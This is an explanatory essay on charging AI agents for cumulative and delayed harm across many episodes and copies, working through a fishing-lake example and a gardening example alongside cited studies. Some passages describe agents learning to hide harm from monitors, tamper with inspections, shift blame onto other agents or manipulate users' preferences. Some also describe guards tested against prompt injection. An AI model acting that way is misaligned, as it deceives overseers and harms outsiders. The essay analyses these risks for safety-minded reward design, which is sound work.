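In the lake example, the budget B is the greatest catch the lake can sustain, 100,000 kg a year, spread over 2,000 trips. If the reserve G is 5,000 kg, or 5% of B, the agent plans to catch 95,000 kg a year, an average of 47.5 kg per trip, and the reserve covers its mistakes. G grows roughly with the square root of K, the number of episodes, so the method fails if the budget is very small compared with K. Brantley and colleagues show that a budget on the order of √K can be enough, whereas an earlier method for a related problem needed one on the order of K^(2/3). For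 a million episodes, that is the difference between 1,000 and 10,000 units, before multiplying by constants that may be large.

The agent still follows a per-episode budget, which is the total divided by K, like the safe catch per trip. If there turn out to be 3,000 trips, an agent that keeps to 47.5 kg on each trip will take 142,500 kg.

A learner that counts its catch as it goes and switches to the null action once B is used up would protect the lake even if the estimate of K were wrong. A bad estimate would affect only how the catch is divided among trips, with the first 2,105 using the whole allowance and the other 895 catching nothing. But this works only if the null action is harmless. Staying in the harbour is harmless, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may do more damage than one that finishes.

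The guarantee also requires that the learner can observe what it consumes, which is easy with fish and hard with a volunteer's patience. Every episode must start from the same state and follow the same rules, so the guarantee doesn't cover cases where earlier episodes make later ones harder or more harmful. The states and actions must come from a finite list, because the algorithm keeps separate estimates for each state-action pair. Brantley and colleagues ran experiments in two small grid worlds, but only on versions of the method without the hard total, so the knapsack guarantee rests on proof alone.

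Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*, also use the word knapsack, but for a budget that the agent must respect within each episode. They believe this describes real situations better than Brantley and colleagues' budget. A per-episode budget fits a car that fills its tank before every journey, but a fishing limit that resets with each trip does not limit a lake's total catch for the year.

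The fish in the lake do grow back. *Online Resource Allocation with Replenishable Budgets* (2026) studies budgets that an agent can restore, and assumes one known action that always puts back at least a fixed amount. When the lake is half full, staying in the harbour comes close to being such an action. But regrowth slows as the fish run out, so the agent can't count on any fixed amount when the stock is nearly gone, which is when it would most need one.

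### A thousand copies and one budget

Brantley and colleagues' learner plays its episodes one after another, so before each one it has a record of how much of the budget it has used. Copies that run at the same time have no such record of one another's use. If a thousand fishing agents each keep their own count against a budget of 100,000 kg, together they can take up to 100 million kg without any agent's count exceeding the budget.

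Dividing the budget gives each agent 100 kg, enough for two full trips at 50 kg. This is safe but wasteful, because an agent with many customers has to stop while others leave their shares unused.

A shared count avoids the waste but can be out of date. If each boat adds its catch only when it returns, a fleet with 1 kg of its allowance left can send out all thousand boats and, at 50 kg each, overshoot by almost 50,000 kg, half the annual budget. In general, the total can reach B + n × c, where B is the budget, n is the number of boats out at once and c is the most that each can catch. A per-episode cap therefore limits the overshoot, but only the count limits the total. Boats could prevent the overshoot by reserving 50 kg before they leave and giving up the unused part when they return. This requires a harbour office that can refuse reservations, which no training objective provides.

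Practice differs from the theory in two more ways. First, Brantley and colleagues' learner makes a new plan before every episode, while a company that has finished training a model usually deploys copies that don't keep learning. The value of K that the developers assumed is then built into the model's behaviour. Second, more than one company may fish the lake. Two companies could each count their own catch perfectly and stay within their own budgets of 100,000 kg, and still empty the lake between them.

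### The same dilution inside an episode

Dividing by a large number of actions can also hide harm within a single episode. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) studies guards that check each action an AI agent proposes and stop the agent if the action looks too risky. Developers can tune such a guard to limit either the share of executed actions that do harm or the share of episodes in which harm occurs.

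Suppose an agent takes 20 actions per episode, and in 30% of episodes the last action sends private data to an outsider. In each of those episodes, 5% of the actions are harmful. A guard that allows up to 10% of actions to be harmful would not intervene, and 30% of episodes would end in a leak. The agent could also lower its rate by adding harmless steps, much as a company could lower its average harm per episode by adding easy episodes.

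Yu and colleagues tested this on 984 recorded episodes from each of two language models in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against misleading instructions hidden in emails and files. The guard tuned on the harm rate per action kept that rate within its limit. But at three of the four reported settings, harm occurred in 13.3%, 13.3% and 22.5% of episodes, the same as with no guard. Guards tuned on whole episodes kept the average share of harmful episodes below their limits. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of counting harm per episode rather than per action, because the per-action guard also judged each action without seeing what came before it.

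Yu and colleagues keep a ledger that covers every action in an episode and doesn't erase a harm if the agent later repairs it, but the ledger starts empty in the next episode. A limit of 10% on harmful episodes would therefore allow leaks in 100,000 of a million episodes. Carrying the ledger over would count all of these leaks, but it would undermine the guarantee, which assumes that future episodes resemble the recorded ones. That assumption fails once earlier episodes have used up something that later ones depend on.

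## How can total harm be divided among the episodes that caused it?

A limit on total harm affects training only if each episode's score reflects its part in the total. Even if the developers know the total, or can calculate it with a model of the lake, they still have to decide how much to subtract from the reward for each trip. This is simple when harm is additive, as with wasted time, but harder when the harm from one episode depends on the others, as with the lake and the shared disk.

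### Equal shares

The simplest rule divides the total harm by the number of episodes and subtracts an equal share from each one. It requires only these two numbers, but it gives an agent almost no reason to limit the harm it does. If one more kilogram of fish does 3 points of harm and 3,000 trips share it, the trip that caught it loses a thousandth of a point. A trip that brings back 10 kg also loses as many points as one that brings back 100 kg.

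Subtracting the total harm from every episode's score would fix the incentive, because each trip's score would then fall by the full amount of any harm it added, but the scores would be noisy. Malialis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016) explain in *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* that an agent with a shared score may be rewarded for a bad action because the others acted well, or punished for a good one because they acted badly. If each of 3,000 catches varies by about 10 kg, chance alone moves the total by about 550 kg. A learning algorithm would need a great many years of fishing to detect that one trip took 5 kg too much.

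### A price per kilogram

Another rule charges for each unit of harm. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives the economists' version, the Pigouvian tax, which sets the charge per unit equal to the marginal external cost, the damage that one more unit does to other people. If the aim is to keep the total within a fixed limit, the right charge is the shadow price. *CLAUSE* (2025), which trains agents to answer questions within limits on text and delay, shows that this price equals the improvement that one more unit of budget would bring.

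The lake's limit is the 100,000 kg of fish that can regrow in a year. Suppose a catch of q kilograms is worth 10q − 0.1q² points to the customer. The next kilogram is then worth 10 − 0.2q points, which falls to zero at 50 kg, so an agent catches 50 kg if there is no charge. With a charge of p points per kilogram, the agent stops when 10 − 0.2q = p, at a catch of 50 − 5p kilograms. The charge that keeps the total catch from N trips at the limit therefore solves N × (50 − 5p) = 100,000.

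| Trips a year | Total catch with no charge | Charge per kg | Catch per trip with the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100,000 kg | 0 | 50 kg |
| 3,000 | 150,000 kg | 3.33 | 33.3 kg |
| 10,000 | 500,000 kg | 8 | 10 kg |

This charge is the λ in the per-episode penalty R − λC, so the right penalty depends on how many times the trained agent will run. An agent trained with a charge of 3.33 would take 33.3 kg on every trip. If people then sent it out 10,000 times a year, it would catch 333,000 kg, more than three times what the lake can replace.

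A small error in the charge can also matter. In the lake example, with 3,000 trips and a charge of 3 instead of 3.33, the agents catch 105,000 kg a year. The fish then run out in about 60 years, compared with 13.5 years without a charge. In the model of *The AI Layoff Trap*, by contrast, even an imprecise tax brings most of the gain, because the loss grows only with the square of the error.

If all trips are alike, a charge of 3.33 and a cap of 33.3 kg have the same effect. A charge does better when a catch is worth more on some trips than on others. Suppose half of the 3,000 trips supply restaurants, for which a catch is worth 20q − 0.1q². With a charge of 8.33, the restaurant trips bring back about 58 kg each and the others about 8 kg each, again totaling 100,000 kg. The fish are worth 16% more than if every trip had stopped at 33.3 kg.

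No central calculation of each trip's catch is needed. *Dynamic Driver Allocation Under Latent Demand Regimes* (2026) derives this result for stores that share a limited number of drivers. Once each driver has a price λ, the joint problem splits into a separate problem for each store, which maximises its own reward minus λ for every driver it uses. Each store needs to know the price but nothing about the other stores.

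*A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) describes a way to find the price, in which a coordinator receives the total consumption and adjusts the price much as the Lagrangian method adjusts λ. Suppose the coordinator starts with no charge for 3,000 trips and adds 1 point for every 25,000 kg of excess catch. The charge rises from 0 to 2, then 2.8, then 3.12, and the catch falls from 150,000 kg to 120,000, then 108,000, then 103,200. The excess catch does no harm in a simulation, but on a real lake it would reduce the fish stock in the first few years.

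One way to avoid fixing N in advance is to make the price an input to the agent. *Ready from Day 1* (2026) does this for a changing population of agents that share warehouse capacity for incoming stock. Each agent responds to the current price, so the same trained policy can serve different numbers of agents. But someone then has to announce a price after deployment, so the charge is partly a feature of the environment.

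Better learning is no substitute for charging agents for the harm they cause. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) discusses a standard example in which traffic can take either of two routes. One always takes 1 unit of time, and the other takes a time equal to the share of traffic on it. An even split gives an average time of 0.75, but if each agent chooses the quicker route, they all end up on the second one and the average rises to 1. A better learning algorithm wouldn't help, because the agents are already choosing the best route under their rewards. A toll of 0.5 on the second route would produce the even split, because it equals the delay that one more agent would impose on the others when half the traffic is on that route.

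### The world without one episode

A difference reward compares what happened with what would have happened without one agent. If z is everything the agents did and G is the total outcome, agent i receives

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z without i).

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* called an early form of this the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees his town as it would be if he had never been born. The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so any action that raises Dᵢ raises the total by the same amount. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) concludes that, in this sense, such a system cannot have a tragedy of the commons, because no agent can gain by making the total worse.

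The rule requires working out what would have happened without a given participant. This is easy in simple crowding problems, where it means counting one fewer visitor. Malialis and colleagues tested the rule on a problem in which tourists choose among six sections of a beach. A section with x visitors is worth x × e^(−x/6) to the group, which is highest at 6 visitors. With 100 tourists, the best arrangement puts 6 in each of five sections and the other 70 in the sixth.

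The seventh visitor to a good section gets a difference reward of about −0.03, while the seventieth visitor to the overcrowded one loses almost nothing. Difference rewards therefore steer agents towards sections that are already overcrowded. This gives the best solution on this beach, but it would lead agents that send emails to write to people whose inboxes are already overloaded.

With five moves per episode, tourists who learned from difference rewards did better than those who learned from the shared total or their own section's score, but they needed at least 15 moves to reach the best arrangement. With 1,000 tourists and 20 sections, difference rewards still did far better than the other two signals, though not as well as a method Malialis and colleagues proposed, which groups sections together and punishes overcrowding more heavily.

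### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, is the usual answer to the question of what a fair division would be. Imagine the agents arriving one at a time in a random order, and charge each for the harm it adds on arrival. Agent i's Shapley value is its average charge over all possible orders. With n agents,

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

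where the sum runs over every group S that excludes i, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the harm if only that group had acted.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists three reasons to call the Shapley value fair. Agents that contribute equally get equal amounts, an agent that makes no difference gets zero, and the amounts add up to the total. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) note in *It Pays to Brag?* that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets these conditions and a fourth. The fourth is that dividing two combined totals gives each agent the sum of its shares from dividing them separately. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses the Shapley value to apportion a group's blame, and cites work by Ferey and Dehez that applies it to court cases in which the damage each person does depends on what earlier people did. The damage from a fishing trip likewise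 depends on the trips before it.

Calculating exact Shapley values requires the harm for every possible group of agents. With 20 agents there are about a million groups, and with 150 there are about 10⁴⁵. The calculation is simpler when the agents are interchangeable. Otherwise, developers can estimate the values by sampling some of the orders in which agents could join the group. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), which trains teams of language models to use tools, describes the full calculation as intractable. It approximates each Shapley value by removing one agent and measuring the change in the result, which is a difference reward under another name.

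Fair charges can also lead to bad choices. Suppose an agent can do its task by one method that causes 3 points of harm by itself, or by another that completes a set of five actions which together cause 10. The other four actions are harmless without the fifth. The Shapley value charges the agent 3 points for the first method and only 2 for the second, so the agent chooses the more harmful one. A difference reward would charge it 3 points for the first and 10 for the second. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove a similar result about credit for useful work. Under their fairness conditions, a creator may choose the version that is worth least to everyone else, even if its value is an arbitrarily small fraction of the best version's.

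*Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compares difference rewards with approximate Shapley values for dividing credit within teams of language models. Difference rewards ranked the right result first 40% of the time, and Shapley values 35%. Both methods ranked it in the top ten about equally often, at 74% and 75%. The paper suggests that Shapley values spread credit too thinly across the team, and recommends difference rewards unless fairness matters most.

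### Room for 100 units and 150 agents

Difference rewards fail when harm is zero up to a threshold and many agents cross it together. Suppose a loss of 300 points occurs if the total goes above 100 units, and 150 agents each add one unit. Removing any one agent leaves 149 units, so the loss still occurs. Every agent's difference reward for harm is therefore zero, although together they caused all of it. With 101 agents, removing any one would prevent the loss, so the full 300 points would be attributed to each agent.

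The Shapley value handles this case more sensibly. If the agents arrive in a random order, the 101st causes the loss. Each of the 150 agents is equally likely to be 101st, so the Shapley value assigns each 1/150 of the harm, or 2 points.

Another method, from *Responsibility and blame*, measures responsibility by how many others would have had to act differently before one person's act mattered. Here 49 others would have to hold back, so each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + 49), or 1/50, and its charge is 6 points. However, the measure doesn't account for how much each person contributed. In one of the paper's examples, two people bear equal responsibility for pollution although one dumped 900 pounds, and the paper concedes that many would blame that person more.

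| Rule | Charge per agent | Charge an agent avoids by stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2 | 0 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 |
| Shadow price for a limit of 100 | 3 | 3 |
| Degree of responsibility | 6 | 6 |

An agent gains 3 points by acting, so it stops only if stopping lowers its charge by more than 3. Under equal shares, one agent's stopping doesn't prevent the loss, so it is still charged its 2 points. The Shapley charge is also too low to make an agent stop. If all 150 agents continue, they gain 450 points and lose 300, for a net gain of 150. If 50 of them stopped, the other 100 would keep all 300 points they gained.

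Those 50 surplus agents cause 6 points of harm each, and the degree of responsibility is the only measure that charges them for all of it. The charges then add up to 900 points, three times the harm. That would be unfair in a court, where the aim is to divide a bill, but in training nobody pays real money, so the charges don't have to add up to the total harm.

The shadow price has a different problem when the agents are copies with the same benefit, because all 150 act at any price below 3 and none act at any price above 3. The price works in the lake example because each agent can catch a little less.

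Difference rewards can still work here if copies of one model each decide independently to act with the same probability. An agent's expected charge is then 300 points times the chance that exactly 100 others act. If the copies start out acting less than about 74% of the time, training settles at about 59%, which keeps the total within 100 units about 97% of the time. If they start above 74%, the total is usually so far over the threshold that one more unit makes no difference, and training pushes them towards always acting. But copies of a language model tend to make the same choice. If they all decide alike, the total is 0 or 150, and one agent's act never changes whether it passes 100.

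### Robots, harvesters and mathematics problems

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies robots that cause harm only in combination, such as warehouse robots that block a narrow corridor when several carry large shelves through it. Each robot first plans its own task. A central monitor then calculates the joint penalty, and an algorithm called RECON divides it according to how much each robot could have reduced the harm, for instance by carrying a smaller shelf. The robots then plan again, still putting their tasks first.

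RECON also adds the same constant to every robot's score before it divides the penalty. Suppose the worst possible penalty is 10 and the current one is 8. One robot could have reduced it to 5, and the other could not have reduced it at all. RECON's formula assigns them about 4.5 and 3.5, so the second robot still bears 43% of the blame. The constant is useful at a threshold, though, because it would make 150 agents share the harm equally where a difference reward would assign them none.

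In three simulated settings, RECON reduced the joint penalty more than difference rewards did. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also tested two real robots on a layout where some harm was unavoidable. The robots were in harmful situations 40.3% of the time with no penalty, 38.9% with difference rewards and 10.3% with a version of RECON that also learned to predict penalties in new situations. The prediction step may explain part of the improvement over difference rewards.

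RECON took about 4 minutes to solve a seabed-sampling problem with 100 robots and 205 minutes to solve a kitchen problem, while difference rewards took 3 and 174 minutes. Computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots. Rustagi and Saisubramanian judge that Shapley values require too much computation for a few hundred agents. All of these methods assume that the monitor already knows how harmful each situation is.

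A tax can also be learned. *LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) adds a central planner to a group of agents. At every step, the planner observes the whole environment and everyone's actions, takes a percentage of each agent's reward, and hands out the proceeds as allowances. Its own reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards, so it learns to tax behaviour that lowers the group's total reward.

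One test was a game called Cleanup, in which agents earn a point for each apple they pick. Waste builds up in the water supply and slows the growth of apples, but cleaning it up earns nothing. With five agents, the planner's taxes produced a division of labour. Two agents harvested full time and paid heavy taxes, one cleaned full time and relied on allowances, and two did some of each. The group did better than groups trained with three other methods. In a smaller game, where some agents must pull levers so that another can leave a room, groups of two and three agents reached the best possible outcome.

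The largest group had only five agents, and Hua and colleagues acknowledge that central planning becomes computationally intensive. A percentage tax also can't charge an agent for harm in a step where the agent earns nothing, and much cumulative harm, such as that from log files left on a disk, comes from such steps.

Research on teams of language models has so far used counterfactual credit mainly to divide up success. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on mathematics problems. One model, the Thinker, writes out reasoning, and the other, the Solver, gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the score the Solver gets alone, so it is zero if the Thinker was redundant and negative if it misled the Solver.

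On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, this credit beat a shared reward for all four pairs of models, as the percentages of correct answers show:

| Model | Shared reward | Counterfactual credit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 |

Each gain is about as large as the variation expected by chance on 500 problems, and each result comes from a single training run. On another test, AMC23, counterfactual credit raised one pair's score from 25% to 35% and lowered another's from 57.5% to 45%. With a different training algorithm, one pair scored 84.4% on MATH500 with counterfactual credit and 87% with a shared reward. Li and colleagues don't claim that either method is better in every case. They tested only teams of two, and counterfactual credit needs extra computation to answer each problem without the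 Thinker.

### From one shared episode to many separate ones

None of these experiments divided harm among separate episodes. The tourists, robots and harvesters acted at the same time in one environment, and each new episode started afresh. Agents in Cleanup share a stock of waste, but it lasts only until the episode ends. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) simulates an agent whose pollution accumulates as it moves towards a goal. The agent learned wasteful behaviour until the researchers added payments that reflected the damage, but this pollution also built up within a limited run.

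It is harder to calculate what would have happened without one episode when the harm comes from many separate episodes. If one fishing trip is removed, every later trip finds a slightly different lake. Calculating a difference reward for each of the 40,000 trips that empty the lake therefore means simulating all the trips after it again, or about 800 million trips in total. A Shapley estimate from a hundred random orders would take about a hundred times as many. That much simulation is feasible when a formula determines each trip, as in the lake example, but not when a language model has to act out every trip.

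A price needs much less information, because it can be subtracted from each trip's reward using only that trip's catch. It therefore fits the per-episode training that developers already use. The price is still wrong if developers misjudge the number of trips, and incomplete if part of the harm becomes visible only after the episode ends.

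## How can harm that appears after an episode ends be fed back into training?

A penalty per kilogram of fish works because someone can weigh the catch before the trip is scored. Other harm appears only after scoring. Suppose a gardening agent spreads compost in one-day episodes and spills a little weed seed each day, and the seedlings come up 60 days later. Assume the gardeners can trace each seedling to the day its seed was spilled, so the delay is the only difficulty.

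The developers could make the episode long enough to include the weeds. They could predict the weeds and penalize the agent for them on the day of the spill. Or they could wait until the weeds appear and then retrain the agent on what it did.

### Longer episodes

An episode of several months would contain both the spill and the weeds, so ordinary training could connect them, but training would be slow. Carlsmith points out that a company can't teach an AI to maximise yearly profit by running many year-long episodes. A simulated garden would run faster, but only people who already know how the weed grows could build one.

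*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) explains why long delays also make learning harder. Most practical algorithms multiply a reward by a factor γ for each step of delay. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. If the gardening agent takes 500 steps a day, weeds that appear 60 days later are 30,000 steps away and count for practically nothing. Raising γ much closer to 1 solves this, but then the score for spilling seed also reflects everything else that happened in those 60 days.

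In one test, an agent had to find a coloured square in a two-room maze, spend 30 seconds collecting apples, and then pick the square of the same colour from a line-up. When the apples gave no reward, agents with γ close enough to 1 learned to look for the square first. When the reward for apples varied, the agents learned more slowly, and with enough variation they failed.

Hung and colleagues' remedy, temporal value transport, uses the agent's memory. When the agent recalls an earlier moment to predict a reward, the algorithm passes credit straight back to that moment, skipping the apples in between. It worked on tasks with delays that defeated standard methods. But it moves credit only within one episode, so it can't help with weeds that come up after the episode ends. It makes long episodes easier to learn from, so the agent also gets better at acting for distant results.

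In any episode of fixed length, harm caused near the end can appear too late to count. If an episode lasts 300 days, seed spilled in the last 60 days comes up after the episode ends, so a fifth of the spill still goes unpenalized. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case, in which a recommender can offer news or clickbait. Clickbait earns more reward immediately but makes users distrust the site. An agent that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait. With a longer fixed episode, the best policy offers news until the last step and then switches to clickbait.

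Longer horizons remove some harms, and Carroll and colleagues cite YouTube's success in reducing clickbait this way. But longer horizons can also reward other harms. In one of their examples, an AI can change what a user wants. If it does, it loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then gains 9, 8, 7 and so on in the steps that follow. If it leaves the user alone, it gains 1 point a step.

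| Steps in the episode | Changing the user | Leaving the user alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

A developer who lengthened episodes from five steps to ten to catch some delayed harm would introduce this one, and would need episodes of at least 16 steps to remove it. Carlsmith also suspects that training on month-long episodes would teach habits of long-range thinking that could lead to more lasting goals.

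### Predicting the harm on the day

Recommender systems often combine short episodes with a forecast of what comes later. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) considers an app that decides whether to alert a user. A rule that counts only the immediate response always sends the alert, because the user can't open an alert that the app didn't send. The harm comes later, when irrelevant alerts have annoyed the user, and the paper predicts this harm with a model of user behaviour learned from data.

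*Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2021) keeps episodes short because an algorithm needs more interactions to learn as episodes get longer. It estimates users' long-term behaviour, such as how many sessions they start per month, from the records of an existing system. It then adds a bonus at the end of each episode to account for the agent's effect on that behaviour.

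For delayed harm, a penalty replaces the bonus. The gardening agent would receive R − Ĥ, where R is the day's task reward and Ĥ is the predictor's estimate that day of future damage.

Even a small charge can work. *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (2020) gives an example with six users and three content providers. Matching each user to their favourite gives the providers three, two and one users, and the provider with one user doesn't survive. If one user moves from the first provider to the second, and another from the second to the third, each provider has two users and all three survive. The two users who move each lose only a tiny amount, so a charge on their original matches slightly larger than that loss would be enough to move them.

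A predictor for the gardening agent could learn from monitoring data, simulations and expert judgment. Monitoring data would pair a record of each past day's work with the weeds that came up 60 days later. This is the only evidence that includes real weeds, but it covers only what earlier agents did, in the weather they had. A simulation can be used to test methods that nobody has tried, but it leaves out whatever its builders didn't know. An expert gardener can judge a new method from a description, but may not know how it will work in this garden.

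Some errors are systematic. In the first 90 days of monitoring data, work from the last 60 days shows no weeds because they have not had time to appear, so a careless analyst would conclude that recent work was cleaner than earlier work. A one-year record would miss any harm that takes two years to appear. Data from ten agents may also mislead developers who plan to run a thousand, if weeds crowd one another out or overwhelm the people who pull them.

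Random errors matter too, because training favors actions whose harm the predictor underestimates. Suppose there are 100 ways to spread the compost, each of which causes 10 weeds, and the predictor's estimates are typically off by 3 in either direction. The lowest of the 100 estimates will be about 2.5 on average. An agent that chooses the method with the lowest predicted harm would be penalized for about 2.5 weeds but cause 10. This gap grows with the number of methods the agent can try.

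The agent can also learn to change what the predictor observes. If the predictor works from a photograph of the soil each evening, an agent that rakes its spilled seed under the surface gets a smaller penalty. Training would reinforce the raking even if the agent had no concept of deception. Similarly, David Lindner said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025) that an agent trained with MONA could still have an incentive to win approval by bad means within a single step.

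Developers could correct these errors by refitting the predictor on the weeds that actually came up. But refitting may undo the benefit of short episodes.

### How refitting can bring back the long horizon

Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that always picks the item with the highest predicted long-term result, such as the viewing time in a user's whole visit. It chooses items one at a time, without planning ahead. Its operators deploy it, record the results, refit the predictor on them, and deploy it again. Carroll and colleagues show that this loop amounts to policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method that alternates between measuring how well the current policy performs and using those measurements to improve its choices. If the predictions are accurate enough, the loop approaches the policy that full long-horizon training would have found.

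Suppose a video site chooses two videos per visit. The first can be an ordinary clip, which people watch for 10 minutes, or part one of a serial, which they watch for 8. The second can be another ordinary clip, which they also watch for 10 minutes, or part two of the serial, which people watch for 30 minutes if they have seen part one and skip otherwise.

At first the site shows ordinary clips, apart from a few random picks. In its records, visits last 20 minutes if they begin with a clip and about 18 if they begin with the serial, so it keeps opening with a clip. But from the random picks it also learns to show part two to anyone who has seen part one. The few visitors who get part one by chance now stay for 38 minutes. After the next refit, the site opens every visit with the serial. It has accepted 2 fewer minutes at the start for 20 more later, although it only picks the option with the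 highest prediction.

The same can happen with a charge for harm. Suppose the predictor learns from the weeds that inspectors record on day 60, and the inspectors check only the beds that have a marker. If a few agents once moved a marker by accident, the inspection records for their episodes would show fewer weeds. The refitted predictor would forecast a smaller charge for moving markers, and training would teach the agent to move them. The agent would be interfering with an inspection two months away, the kind of behaviour a short horizon was meant to prevent.

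Carroll and colleagues caution that accurate predictions of long-term results are hard to get, real environments keep changing, and real recommenders are more complicated than this loop. Nobody has studied how much these factors weaken the effect. Still, Carroll and colleagues suggest that such a system's effective horizon is the longest one in the measures it optimises, however short-sighted each choice looks.

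The number of refits affects how far ahead the system can learn to plan. *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023) improves an existing recommender once, against a learned estimate of its long-run value. The new policy therefore accounts for what the old one would have gone on to do, but not for what its own successors might do. One round could still be enough to teach the marker trick if the first batch of data contained moved markers. Stopping after one round also leaves any remaining errors in the predictor for the agent to exploit.

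Developers could avoid part of this trade-off by refitting the predictor only on data that the agent's conduct can't affect. For example, gardeners could scatter known amounts of seed in test beds, count the weeds, and use those counts alone. The predictor could still be wrong about anything the agent does that the gardeners never tried.

### Retraining on incidents

Retraining doesn't need a forecast, so it can catch harm that nobody foresaw. When weeds come up, the developers find the records of the days that caused them, mark those episodes as bad, and train the agent on them. This is slow, since a thousand copies would complete 60,000 episodes before the first seedling appeared.

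Some safety researchers worry that penalising harm found later could also teach an agent to hide it for longer. Suppose the agent has learned to rake seed under the soil, and the developers penalise it for the weeds they find 60 days later. It may stop hiding seed, or it may learn to hide seed only where the developers won't find it, for instance by dumping it in a neighbour's field. In the second case, training has turned an agent that pursued the evening's score into one that acts on what people will discover in two months. By Carlsmith's definition, the incentivized episode now extends to the date of discovery.

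Selection can have the same result even if no model changes its goals. Imagine 100 candidate models, of which 95 care only about the day's score and hide seed whenever that raises it. The other five care about results months ahead and hide seed only where nobody will look. If each round of retraining removes half of the models that get caught, about three of the 95 remain after five rounds, along with all five of the others.

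However, models that never hide damage would survive just as well. The outcome therefore depends on how common each kind of model is at the start and how easily hidden damage escapes notice. Both are unknown for real systems, so the size of the risk is also unknown.

A company would plausibly notice hidden damage from an agent that writes faulty software, because its own customers would complain and it would eventually lose money. It is less likely to notice cumulative harm, which often falls on outsiders, such as the neighbour with the weeds, who may not know whom to complain to.

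Developers can also use incidents to improve their measurements, without penalising individual episodes. If they discover that agents rake spilled seed into the soil, they can weigh the seed bags before and after each day's work, so that a spill counts on the day it happens. An agent's score then doesn't depend on whether somebody later finds the weeds.

### Charging for harm but never crediting gains

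A more direct way to keep a long horizon safe would be to give the agent its reward for the day, minus a penalty for any later harm, with no credit for later benefits. This seems to preserve the safety benefit of a short horizon, because the best future outcome for the agent is to receive no penalty, and it already achieves that by finishing its work without causing later harm.

But an expected charge also gives the agent a reason to influence the future. If it expects a charge of 10 points, making the charge disappear is worth as much to it as a later reward of 10 points. It could do this by spilling less seed, but also by misleading the inspectors or making the damage look like another agent's work. If it is charged for every weed in the garden, including those it didn't cause, it also gains by keeping other people out.

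The restriction can limit the size of the motive to tamper. An agent can't gain more by tampering than the charge it would otherwise incur, whereas later rewards may have no upper limit. Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for a simple setting in which an AI can permanently change a user's preferences. If the changed user would give higher ratings on average from then on, a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile. The benefit of avoiding a charge with a fixed maximum can't keep growing with the horizon. If the largest possible charge is 2 points, the agent has no reason to give up 3 points of today's reward to avoid it.

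If weeds spread by 1% a day, one unit of seed becomes about 38 units after a year, so a charge with a maximum of 2 points would leave out most of the damage. Without a maximum, though, the agent's incentive to hide the seed would grow along with the weeds.

### A price that people set in advance

A fixed penalty lets the developers account for later harm without making the agent's reward depend on what happens later. They might estimate that a gram of spilled seed contains 500 seeds, that a tenth of them sprout, and that each weed takes a minute to pull. Each gram then means 50 minutes of weeding. They set the penalty per gram to reflect this before training begins and apply it on the day of the spill. The agent would gain nothing by interfering with an inspection on day 60, because the penalty is the same whatever the inspectors find.

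The penalty can be wrong. If it assumes that a tenth of spilled seeds sprout, but a fifth sprout in a wet year, it is half what it should be, and further training with the same penalty won't correct the error. The penalty also covers only harms that somebody thought to measure, and the agent can still gain by making the spill look smaller when it happens.

People will want to change the penalty for spilling when they see the weeds. If they change it only between training runs, no episode earns more reward for hiding its weeds. Pressure to influence what happens after the episode could still return if developers compared several trained models and kept the one with the fewest recorded weeds, since this would favour a model that hid them well. A weaker form could return if software reset the penalty every week from the agents' own recorded weeds. The penalty would then be a refitted predictor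 with one parameter, and agents that hid their weeds would lower it for every copy.

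## Should the limit sit in the environment or in the training objective?

Developers who build a penalty for harm into training have to guess how many copies will run, and a wrong guess stays in the model until they retrain it. The alternative is to limit the harm where it happens. At the lake, a harbour office could set a quota by weighing every catch and stopping all fishing for the year once the total reaches 100,000 kg. It could instead set a price by charging a fee per kilogram, or a rate limit by allowing each boat one landing a day.

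| | Quota on the total | Price at the harbour | Rate limit per account | Training penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does someone need to know how many instances will run? | No, only the safe total | Yes, unless the office keeps adjusting the price | Yes | Yes, before deployment |
| Does it bind other developers' models? | Yes, if they use the harbour | Yes, if they use the harbour | Yes | No |
| How can someone evade it? | Land the fish elsewhere | Land elsewhere or under-report | Open more accounts | Use a model without the penalty |
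| Who sets it? | Whoever controls the resource | Whoever controls the resource | The service | The developer |
| What does it cost harmless users? | Late arrivals get nothing | Everyone pays | Busy honest users wait | The agent holds back even where no harm would follow |
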